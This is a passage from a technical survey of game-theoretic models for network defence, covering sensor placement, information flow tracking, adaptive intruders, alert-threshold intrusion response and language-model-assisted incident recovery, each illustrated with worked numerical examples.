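The paper compares three kinds of intruder. The first knows exactly where the sensors are. The second knows nothing about their placement and treats every possibility as equally likely. The third has beliefs drawn from a probability distribution that the defender knows and may have shaped by leaking hints. The defender gains from these beliefs only when they differ from the real placement, although the paper's abstract calls them accurate.

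A six-node example shows how much an intruder gains from knowing where the sensor is. Two short routes, through B or C, each succeed with probability 0.80 if there is no sensor on them, and a longer route succeeds with probability 0.35. The defender has one sensor. An intruder who knows its location takes a short route without the sensor and succeeds with probability 0.80. An intruder who thinks the sensor is equally likely to be at any of the four middle nodes expects a short route to succeed with probability 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, and Kouam and Rass give 0.60 as the average result in this case.

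Randomising would do better than either. If the defender tossed a coin to put the sensor at B or C, an intruder who knew about the coin but not how it had landed would succeed with probability 0.40 on either short route and 0.35 on the long one. The worst case of 0.80 therefore comes from using a fixed placement that the intruder has found. The claim that security staff can't work with random placements is doubtful, since the police at Los Angeles airport did so with a program that printed a new schedule for them.

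Kouam and Rass tested the method on attack graphs for two robots and for Unguard, a deliberately insecure web application. They compared the best placement with a simple rule that puts sensors on the shortest route to a target. The table shows the intruder's chance of success against five sensors in the two larger cases, with an average of two steps per visit.

| System | Size of the graph | Shortest-route rule | Best placement |
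|---|---|---|---|
| MiR100, a robot that moves goods around a site | 16 nodes, 24 edges | 0.167 | 0.025 |
| Unguard | 33 nodes, 57 edges | 0.275 | 0.09 |

On the MiR100, the best placement was the same for all three kinds of intruder. Most routes pass through a few bottlenecks, like the bridge at the end of two roads, so knowing about the sensors helps an intruder little. Unguard has four largely independent ways in and no node that lies on all of them, so the best placement depends on what the intruder knows. The defender does best there with sensors on shared nodes, such as a database server on two of the four routes. The shortest-route rule does badly because the intruder takes a parallel route.

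These success rates assume that a sensor never misses an intruder. If sensors missed one intruder in ten, a single two-step route past a sensor would succeed 4.4 per cent of the time, which is more than the 2.5 per cent for the whole robot.

### Marking suspicious data

Another way to find an intruder is to track data as it moves through a system. *A Game Theoretic Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2018) studies systems that tag data from suspicious sources, such as a network connection. The tags spread with the data, so if a program reads a tagged file, whatever it writes is also tagged. At chosen points, called traps, the system stops tagged data and checks it against security rules, such as a rule that data from a certain source should never reach a certain file.

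The defender has to tag enough data to catch the intruder, but tagging everything would slow the computers down and set off false alarms. For each program and file, the defender therefore decides whether to tag the data that passes through it, whether to put a trap there, and which rules to check.

The attack has several stages, each with its own destinations. The intruder has to reach a destination in every stage, in order, and can give up at any time. Both players know the graph, but only the intruder knows which stage the attack has reached. These are the payoffs in the main test:

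| Event | Intruder | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder completes stage 1, 2, 3 or 4 | +100, +200, +500 or +1,200 | −100, −200, −500 or −1,200 |
| Defender detects the intruder | −2,000 | +2,000 |
| Tag, trap or rule at one point | 0 | Up to −50 each |

The first two rows alone would make the game zero-sum. The third row changes this, because a slower computer hurts the defender without helping the intruder. The defender may therefore do better to leave some points unguarded. The defender's payoff is 4,000 higher if it catches an intruder before the first stage than if all four stages succeed. Using a tag, a trap and one rule at a point that carries all the traffic lowers the payoff by 150, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of detection by more than 3.75 percentage points.

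The intruder makes a similar calculation before each stage. After three stages, the final stage is worth trying if the risk of detection is below 37.5 per cent, provided that a detected intruder keeps the rewards from earlier stages. If a detected intruder loses them, the limit is 30 per cent. The paper's definitions can be read either way.

With only one stage, the equilibrium looks like the one Washburn and Wood found for smugglers. The defender tags and inspects data at the points of a minimum cut, with the same chance of detection at each, and every route the intruder uses crosses exactly one of these points.

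With several stages, a Nash equilibrium is too hard to compute, so Moothedath and colleagues look for a correlated equilibrium, in which a neutral mediator privately recommends a move to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice. The researchers split each side into many small players, one for each decision at each point of the graph, which learn by playing repeatedly. The result is stable only against a change to one decision at a time. This is a weak guarantee, because detection at a point requires a tag, a trap and the right rules together. If a defender has none of these anywhere, adding any one of them costs money and catches nobody, so doing nothing counts as stable.

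For their experiment, Moothedath and colleagues used the first day's logs from an exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which hired attackers spent three days stealing information from a mock target. A deceptive email led the victim to a website with malicious advertisements, which exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser. The attackers then looked around the machine, installed a backdoor program, and began to copy data out.

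The logs produced a graph with about 132,000 nodes and 2 million edges, which Moothedath and colleagues pruned to 30 nodes. On this smaller graph, the players' payoffs settled after a finite number of rounds, and the defender's payoff fell as tagging and inspection became more expensive. The pruning started from the known destinations of the attack, but a defender in the middle of a real intrusion doesn't know which 30 of the 132,000 nodes matter. The test therefore shows that the algorithm works on a small graph, but not that it would have caught the attackers.

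### Intruders who change route

In the layered-defence game of Ling and colleagues, the defender tries to slow the intruder down. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026) restate and extend the model in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*. Every edge of the attack graph is a control, such as a password check or a firewall. Each attempt to get past a control takes a certain time and succeeds with a known probability, which never rises after a failure. After a fixed number of failures, the control locks the intruder out permanently. The intruder can switch to another exposed control at any moment and come back later.

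An intruder who reaches the target after time *T* gets a payoff of exp(−λ*T*), where λ measures how fast the payoff shrinks. This is the delay factor again, with a value below 1. Even a persistent intruder who wants to stay for a year can be in a hurry to reach the valuable data. Tan and colleagues also point out that the time an attempt takes can represent the risk of detection during it.

The defender divides a fixed total delay among the controls. The total is limited because delays also annoy legitimate users.

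To plan a defence, the defender needs to know what the best intruder would do. Suppose two controls are exposed, and an attempt on either takes an hour. An attempt on the first has a 30 per cent chance of success, which drops to 10 per cent after a failure. An attempt on the second always has a 20 per cent chance. The intruder should try the first once and then turn to the second.

The Gittins index makes this into a general rule. It comes from the problem of a gambler choosing which of several slot machines to play next. Roughly, the index of a route is the best rate of return an intruder could get by working on it, with the freedom to stop at any point. Because the index includes later gains, a route with a difficult first control and an easy second one can have a high index. The best plan is always to work on the route with the highest current index. Since each index depends only on its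 own route, the intruder doesn't need to consider the routes in combination. With ten routes that can each be in ten states, there are ten billion combinations but only 100 indices.

The defender can then find the best delays by repeatedly making the small change that hurts the intruder most. Ling and colleagues tested this method on made-up cases.

A defender who ignores the intruder's freedom to switch between ways in can lose badly. Suppose the defender has ten hours of delay to distribute, and the intruder's payoff halves with every hour. One way in is a backup server, which an attack always breaches eventually. The other is a set of 1,000 employee accounts, each of which allows one guess at the password, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, before it locks.

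An intruder who commits to one account succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. Ten hours of delay make the backup server worth about the same, since 1/2¹⁰ is 1/1,024. A defender who expects the intruder to commit to one route therefore puts all the delay on the server. But an intruder who can switch tries every account in turn, with no delay, and gets in 63 per cent of the time.

The defender should put only about 2.6 hours on the server and divide the rest among the accounts, which makes each guess take about 27 seconds. This reduces the intruder's average payoff from 0.63 to 0.16. With 20 hours of delay and a million accounts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being breached per guess, the naive plan still gives the intruder 0.63, while the best plan gives 0.08. The ratio between the two keeps growing as the numbers increase, so the naive plan can do arbitrarily worse than the best one.

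Ling and colleagues' solution covers only routes that share no controls. Tan and colleagues extend the index to graphs whose routes branch and rejoin, and show why this matters with another example. An intruder can take a sure route that needs 2.5 units of time, or spend 1 unit on a control that opens up 20 others. Each of these takes 0.1 units and can be attempted only once, with a one-in-ten chance of success. With λ = 1, the sure route is worth 0.0821 and the branching one 0.1769.

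Redrawing this graph as 21 separate routes would mean copying the first control 20 times. The intruder would then seem to need a whole unit of time for each of the 20 chances, and the sure route would look best. The redrawn graph would understate the danger by more than half.

### What the defender has to know

All these games need an attack graph that lists every route an intruder could take. Kouam and Rass used an AI hacking tool to produce the one for Unguard, and they note that different agents produce different graphs. A route missing from the graph would have a sensor on it only by chance. With two steps per visit, an intruder on an unlisted two-step route would succeed 44 per cent of the time, however well the defender had guarded the listed routes.

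In Cut-The-Rope and the sensor game, the defender also needs to know how quickly the intruder moves, and in the layered-defence game, the defender needs to know how often each attempt on a control succeeds. Small errors in these estimates matter more on long routes, because the chances of completing each step multiply. If the intruder takes an average of four steps between the defender's visits instead of two, the chance of getting through five steps in that time rises from 13 to 33 per cent.

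Finally, most of the games assume that detection leads to a complete clean-up. Detection ends Moothedath and colleagues' game, and in Cut-The-Rope it always removes the backdoor. If the clean-up worked only half the time, checking the mail server in the earlier example would leave the intruder a 38 per cent chance of reaching the database instead of 30 per cent. Rass and colleagues' game is the exception, because experts can include the chance that a defence fails in their ratings. Ling and colleagues' game has no clean-up, because the defender never catches the intruder and can only delay them.

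## Deciding when to respond to uncertain alerts

Many defenders run an intrusion detection system, software that scans logs and network traffic and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. Ordinary users also set off these alerts. A defender who reacts to every alert keeps locking out legitimate users, but waiting for certainty gives an intruder more time.

Researchers model this choice as a one-sided partially observable stochastic game. A stochastic game runs in rounds, and its state changes between rounds depending on both players' moves and on chance. "One-sided" means that only the defender lacks full information. The intruder knows the state, such as whether an intrusion is under way, and also sees the defender's alerts and past moves, while the defender sees only the alerts.

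Few real intruders know this much. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for assuming that they do: some intruders are insiders, a defender seldom knows what an intruder can see, and the assumption makes the game easier to solve. The only belief to track is then the defender's, which the intruder can also calculate. If both players were uncertain, each would need a belief about the other's belief, and so on.

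### How much an alert changes the belief

Suppose an intruder is present 1 per cent of the time. In any hour, the system raises an alert with probability 0.5 if there is an intruder and 0.05 if there isn't, so an alert is ten times as likely during an intrusion. Out of 10,000 hours, 100 have an intruder, and 50 of those produce an alert. The other 9,900 hours produce 495 alerts. Only 50 of the 545 alerts come from intrusions, so after one alert the defender should put the probability of an intruder at 9.2 per cent.

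This is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an intruder start at 1 to 99, and each alert multiplies them by ten. After a second alert they are 100 to 99, a belief of 50 per cent, and a third alert raises the belief to 91 per cent. An hour without an alert multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.95, so a quiet hour after the second alert lowers the belief from 50 to 35 per cent.

The second alert counts in full only if it is independent of the first, given whether there is an intruder. If a badly configured program raises the same alert every hour, the second alert should leave the belief at 9.2 per cent. A defender who treats it as fresh evidence will greatly overestimate the chance of an intruder.

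The defender also has to allow for an intrusion that started between the alerts. If intruders start with probability 1 per cent in any hour, the belief rises from 9.2 to 10.1 per cent before the second alert, which then raises it to 53 per cent instead of 50. But the intruder chooses when to start, so the defender can calculate a belief only by assuming a strategy for the intruder, whereas the pursuers in an earlier section assumed that a fugitive was equally likely to make any move. In equilibrium, the intruder has no reason to abandon the strategy the defender assumes.

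### Why the defender needs a threshold

Suppose cutting off the network costs 10 in lost business, and an intruder who is never stopped does 100 of damage. A defender who has to act now or never should cut it off if they believe the probability of an intrusion is above 10 per cent.

The defender can also wait one more hour before making a final decision, at an extra cost of 5 if an intruder is there. With a belief of 12 per cent, acting at once costs 10. Waiting has an expected cost of 7.64: 0.6 in extra damage, 1.04 for cutting off the network if an alert arrives, and 6 for intruders who raise no alert and are not stopped. The defender should therefore wait. With this option, the defender should act at once only if the belief is above about 16 per cent.

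In a longer game the defender can keep waiting, but the best rule still has this form. The average cost of acting now, plotted against the belief, is a straight line. The average cost of each plan for waiting is also a straight line, and the defender picks the lowest of these at each belief, so the cost of waiting is a curve that can bend downwards but never upwards. Acting is better where this curve lies above the line for acting, which can happen only on one unbroken stretch of beliefs. If the defender is certain that there is an intruder, waiting only adds damage, so this stretch reaches up to 100 per cent. The defender therefore only has to find the belief above which to act. This argument applies to a single defensive action against an intruder whose chance of starting is fixed.

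### A game in which both sides choose their moment

In an optimal stopping problem, a decision maker chooses the best moment to take an action that is hard to undo. Both players face such a problem in the intrusion game in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023). The intruder can "stop" twice, first to start the intrusion and then to end it. The defender can stop seven times, each time with a stronger measure. The defender begins by revoking users' certificates, then blocks suspicious addresses, then drops traffic that sets off alerts, and ends by closing the gateway to everybody.

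Each round lasts 30 seconds. The table shows the defender's payoff per round, where *l* is the number of measures the defender has left. The game is zero-sum.

| What happens in the round | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|
| No intrusion, defender waits | 0 |
| No intrusion, defender acts | −2/*l* |
| Intrusion, defender waits | −1 |
| Intrusion, defender acts | 20/*l* |
| Intruder leaves | 0 |

With *l* measures left, the chance that an intrusion fails in a given round is 1/(2*l*), so it rises from 7 per cent with all seven left to 50 per cent with one. Using the last measure ends the game.

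The researchers chose these numbers, which set a low penalty for false alarms. Closing the gateway when nobody has broken in carries a penalty of 2, the same as one minute of intrusion. An online shop might set a higher penalty for false alarms, which would raise the thresholds.

Hammar and Stadler prove that the defender has a best response with one threshold for each number of remaining measures. The threshold is lowest when all seven measures remain and highest when only one does, so the defender revokes certificates on weak evidence but closes the gateway only on strong evidence. The proof requires that a larger number of alerts always be stronger evidence of an intrusion. This held for almost all pairs of alert counts in the data they collected.

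The intruder also has thresholds, but they apply to the defender's probability of acting. If the defender becomes more likely to act as the belief rises, an intruder who is still outside should break in only when that probability is low enough, and one who is already inside should leave once it gets too high.

If alerts revealed intrusions with certainty, neither side would have to randomise. The defender would act only when there was an intrusion, so the intruder would never start one. When alerts are unreliable, the equilibrium strategies Hammar and Stadler found are random, and the defender's probability of acting rises gradually with its belief that an intrusion is under way. An intruder who can calculate that belief could easily exploit a fixed threshold by leaving just before the belief reached it.

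The defender does worst when it puts the probability of an intrusion at about 25 per cent. An intruder benefits from the defender's uncertainty, which is greatest at 50 per cent, but by then the defender may already have used up its defensive measures.

### Learning the thresholds on a copy of the network

Finding an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for games of this kind, so Hammar and Stadler let the two players improve against each other in a simulator. Their algorithm works as follows:

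1. Both players start with random thresholds, seven for the defender and 14 for the intruder.
2. Each player looks for the best thresholds against the other's current strategy. The program shifts all of that player's thresholds slightly at random, simulates a game with the shift and another with the opposite shift, and moves towards whichever did better. It repeats this many times.
3. Each player adds the new thresholds to a list of all those found so far. The player's new strategy is to pick from the list at random.
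4. The process stops when neither player could gain much by switching to a best response.

Like the double oracle, this method adds one best response at a time, but it gives all of them equal weight.

The simulator needs an estimate of how many alerts to expect. To get one, Hammar and Stadler built a working copy of a company network with 31 devices, including web servers and databases, and ran Snort on it, a widely used program that detects and blocks intrusions. Automated clients used the services while an automated attacker scanned for weaknesses, guessed passwords and exploited known flaws. The researchers recorded the alerts, weighted by priority, over 23,000 rounds. In most rounds the weighted total was below 1,000 with or without an attacker, but very large totals were much more common during attacks.

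Training took about five hours. A similar method that trains neural networks instead of thresholds converged much more slowly. The threshold theorem helps in practice because searching for seven numbers is easier than searching for a whole strategy.

Hammar and Stadler compared the learned defence with two simple rules in the copied network. One rule takes a measure after any alert, and the other does so after Snort has dropped 100 packets. Intrusions lasted two rounds on average against the learned defence and three against the Snort rule. They lasted almost no time against the any-alert rule, but only because that rule tended to use up every measure before an intruder arrived. The learned defence blocked the largest share of attack traffic, but also slightly more client traffic than the Snort rule. Both simple rules did worse as the intruder learned to exploit them.

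The learned strategies did almost as well in the copied network as in the simulator, which Hammar and Stadler think suggests they would also work in a real one. But the simulator's alert data came from the same copy, with the same kinds of clients and attacks. The similar results show that a model with only three states (no intrusion, intrusion and game over) can describe this network well enough to plan a defence, but not that the network behaves like a company's. Hammar and Stadler did not test the strategies on a live network, for safety reasons.

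### When the defender's model is wrong

The stopping game assumes that both players know how often alerts occur and how effective each measure is. Real defenders make mistakes about such things. In 2017, security researchers first took the NotPetya malware for a version of the Petya ransomware, so many organisations prepared for extortion, but its makers had designed it to destroy data.

Hammar and colleagues built their later game, about advanced persistent threats, around such mistakes. Its state is the number of compromised servers. In each round the intruder can try to compromise another server, and the defender can either wait or recover all the servers at once, which interrupts service. The defender's loss from an intrusion rises with the number of compromised servers. As in FlipIt, one move takes everything back, but here the defender can use alerts to help time it.

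The defender doesn't know the true model of the game and works with conjectures about it:

1. The defender keeps a list of candidate models, each with a probability. The candidates may differ in the number of clients, the chance that an attack succeeds, or the number of rounds the intruder plans ahead.
2. After each round the defender uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the candidates that fit the alerts and lower the rest.
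3. The defender draws one candidate at random from these probabilities, works out how the intruder would behave if it were true, and updates the belief about the servers.
4. The defender simulates the possible moves for the next few rounds, followed by a simple base strategy, and makes the move with the lowest expected cost. This is called rollout.

The intruder revises conjectures in the same way but has a big advantage, because the model assumes that the intruder knows both the state and the defender's conjectures.

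Hammar and colleagues prove that, if the true model stays the same, the probabilities eventually concentrate on the candidate models that fit the observations best. These may still be wrong, as in one test where attacks always succeeded but the defender considered only success rates up to 80 per cent. Play may never settle, but they prove that if it does, it reaches a Berk–Nash equilibrium, where each player does as well as possible given the best available conjectures.

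A third result is that rollout is never worse than the base strategy, judged by the defender's own conjectures. If those conjectures also predict the game correctly for the ℓ rounds that the defender looks ahead, the gap between rollout's cost and the best possible cost is at most 2γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) times the base strategy's gap, where γ is the discount factor for future costs. For γ = 0.9 and a lookahead of one round, this multiplier is 18, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement over the base strategy. The multiplier falls below 1 only when the defender looks ahead at least 29 rounds, and computing time grows exponentially with the lookahead.

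In simulations, the defender identified the right one of two candidate intruders after five rounds and the right one of two possible client numbers after 18. When the number of clients changed every round, the conjectures never settled. The defence converged in about 7 minutes with two candidate intruders and in more than two hours with eight. Two older methods took roughly 15 and 80 hours, but they look for a different kind of equilibrium, and Hammar and colleagues say the times are not directly comparable.

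Only one test used a copied network, which had 64 servers. The meaning of the alerts changed halfway through. The table shows how often clients and the intruder set off each type of alert.

| Alert | Client, before | Intruder, before | Client, after | Intruder, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Medium priority | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| High priority | 5% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

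Before the change, a medium-priority alert is three times as likely to come from the intruder as from a client. Afterwards the odds are reversed, so a rule that blocks on medium-priority alerts mostly blocks clients. The adaptive defender and a rule that blocked on high-priority alerts interfered least with clients, while the adaptive defender and the medium-priority rule blocked the most attack traffic.

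The adaptive defender therefore combined the strengths of both rules, but the test covered easier conditions than the theory does. The true model was always one of the defender's two candidates, so the defender never made the kind of mistake NotPetya's victims made. The intruder attacked in every round and never adapted. Cases where the true model is not among the candidates, or where the intruder also learns, have been tested only in simulations.

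### A user who may be an intruder

An intruder with a stolen password looks like an employee and can try to behave like one. In *A Dynamic Games Approach*, a 2019 model by Linan Huang and Quanyan Zhu, both players hide something.

In Huang and Zhu's model, the user is either legitimate or an intruder, and the defender is either sophisticated, with good detection, or primitive. Neither knows the other's type. The model divides the attack into stages, from a phishing email through gaining higher access rights to tampering with the sensors of a chemical plant. After each stage, both players revise their beliefs about the other's type.

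Suppose 1 user in 100 is an intruder. A legitimate user asks for administrator rights one time in ten, and an intruder always does. A request then raises the defender's belief that the user is an intruder to 9.2 per cent, just as the first alert did. If an intruder also asks only one time in ten, a request leaves the belief at 1 per cent, but the intruder gets the rights far less often and so moves more slowly.

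Defenders can also bluff. If only sophisticated defenders ask for a second proof of identity, an intruder learns the defender's type at the first login. If primitive defenders ask for it too, the intruder stays uncertain of the defender's type, but the request also annoys legitimate users. Because security measures hurt these users as well as intruders, the game isn't zero-sum.

The solution is a perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium. At every stage, each type of player does as well as possible given their beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. This equilibrium is awkward to compute because beliefs are worked out forwards from the first stage, while strategies are worked out backwards from the last. Huang and Zhu's algorithm finds the strategies for a given sequence of beliefs, updates the beliefs to fit those strategies, and repeats.

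They conclude from their case study of the chemical plant that defence at the final stage usually comes too late against a well-prepared intruder. A defender who learns from the user's behaviour also forces an intruder to be more cautious, which reduces the damage even if the defender never identifies the intruder. The stopping game has no such effect, because its intruder chooses when to attack but not how noisily.

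### From papers to working networks

Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, reviewed 80 papers that apply game theory to computer security, 26 of them about advanced persistent threats. They found that every model gives at least some guidance. They also write that, to their knowledge, defenders hardly use any of the models in practice, but they did not survey companies.

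Collins and colleagues identify two problems in the papers themselves. To calculate an equilibrium, a defender usually has to know the intruder's abilities and preferences, which defenders don't know. Many models also use one fixed set of numbers and include no method for updating them. Collins and colleagues recommend models that build in uncertainty about the intruder, learn from unreliable alerts, and take their numbers from existing security standards, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

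Most of the papers in the review date from 2017 to 2022, so it mostly covers work from before the games tested on copied networks. Those games follow much of the review's advice. The defender is unsure whether there is an intruder, the alert frequencies come from measurements, and the adaptive version can revise its numbers.

The copied networks may be unrealistic in other ways. Their clients choose services at random, whereas real employees all log in on Monday morning and install updates on the same day, which can set off many alerts at once. The attacks use flaws that were public by 2017 and that detection software recognizes easily. An intruder who uses a stolen password and ordinary administrators' tools may set off no more alerts than an employee, and the defender's belief would then never rise to the threshold. This matters most against intruders who stay for a long time, such as those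 behind BRICKSTORM.

Defenders also have to turn a strategy into commands. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, note that models of this kind produce advice such as "defend this host" without the steps for doing so, and that human operators still handle most incidents by following prepared playbooks. In their system, a rollout planner decides which server to repair first, for example one that connects two infected parts of the network. A small language model then writes the commands, and the system tests them on a copy of the network before using them.

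On a test network with five servers and three kinds of attack, the system recovered 15.1 per cent faster on average than much larger language models working without a planner. Its recovery rate was 33.6 per cent higher, and it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. However, the network was small, and the planner treats each server's state as independent of the others, although attacks spread between them.

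In this system, infections spread with given probabilities, and the intruder is no longer a player who reacts to the repairs. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same simplification to handle larger networks. A network of 20 servers that are each either safe or compromised has more than a million possible states. Grouping the servers into, say, four zones and recording only whether each zone contains a compromised server reduces this to 16 states. The method adapts to a change in the network within seconds, and it matched the best results on CAGE-2, a benchmark on which researchers have tested more than 35 methods. Because of the simplification, the defender has to notice when the intruder changes strategy and update the model, and no longer has a guarantee that a strategy holds up against an intruder who has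 studied it.
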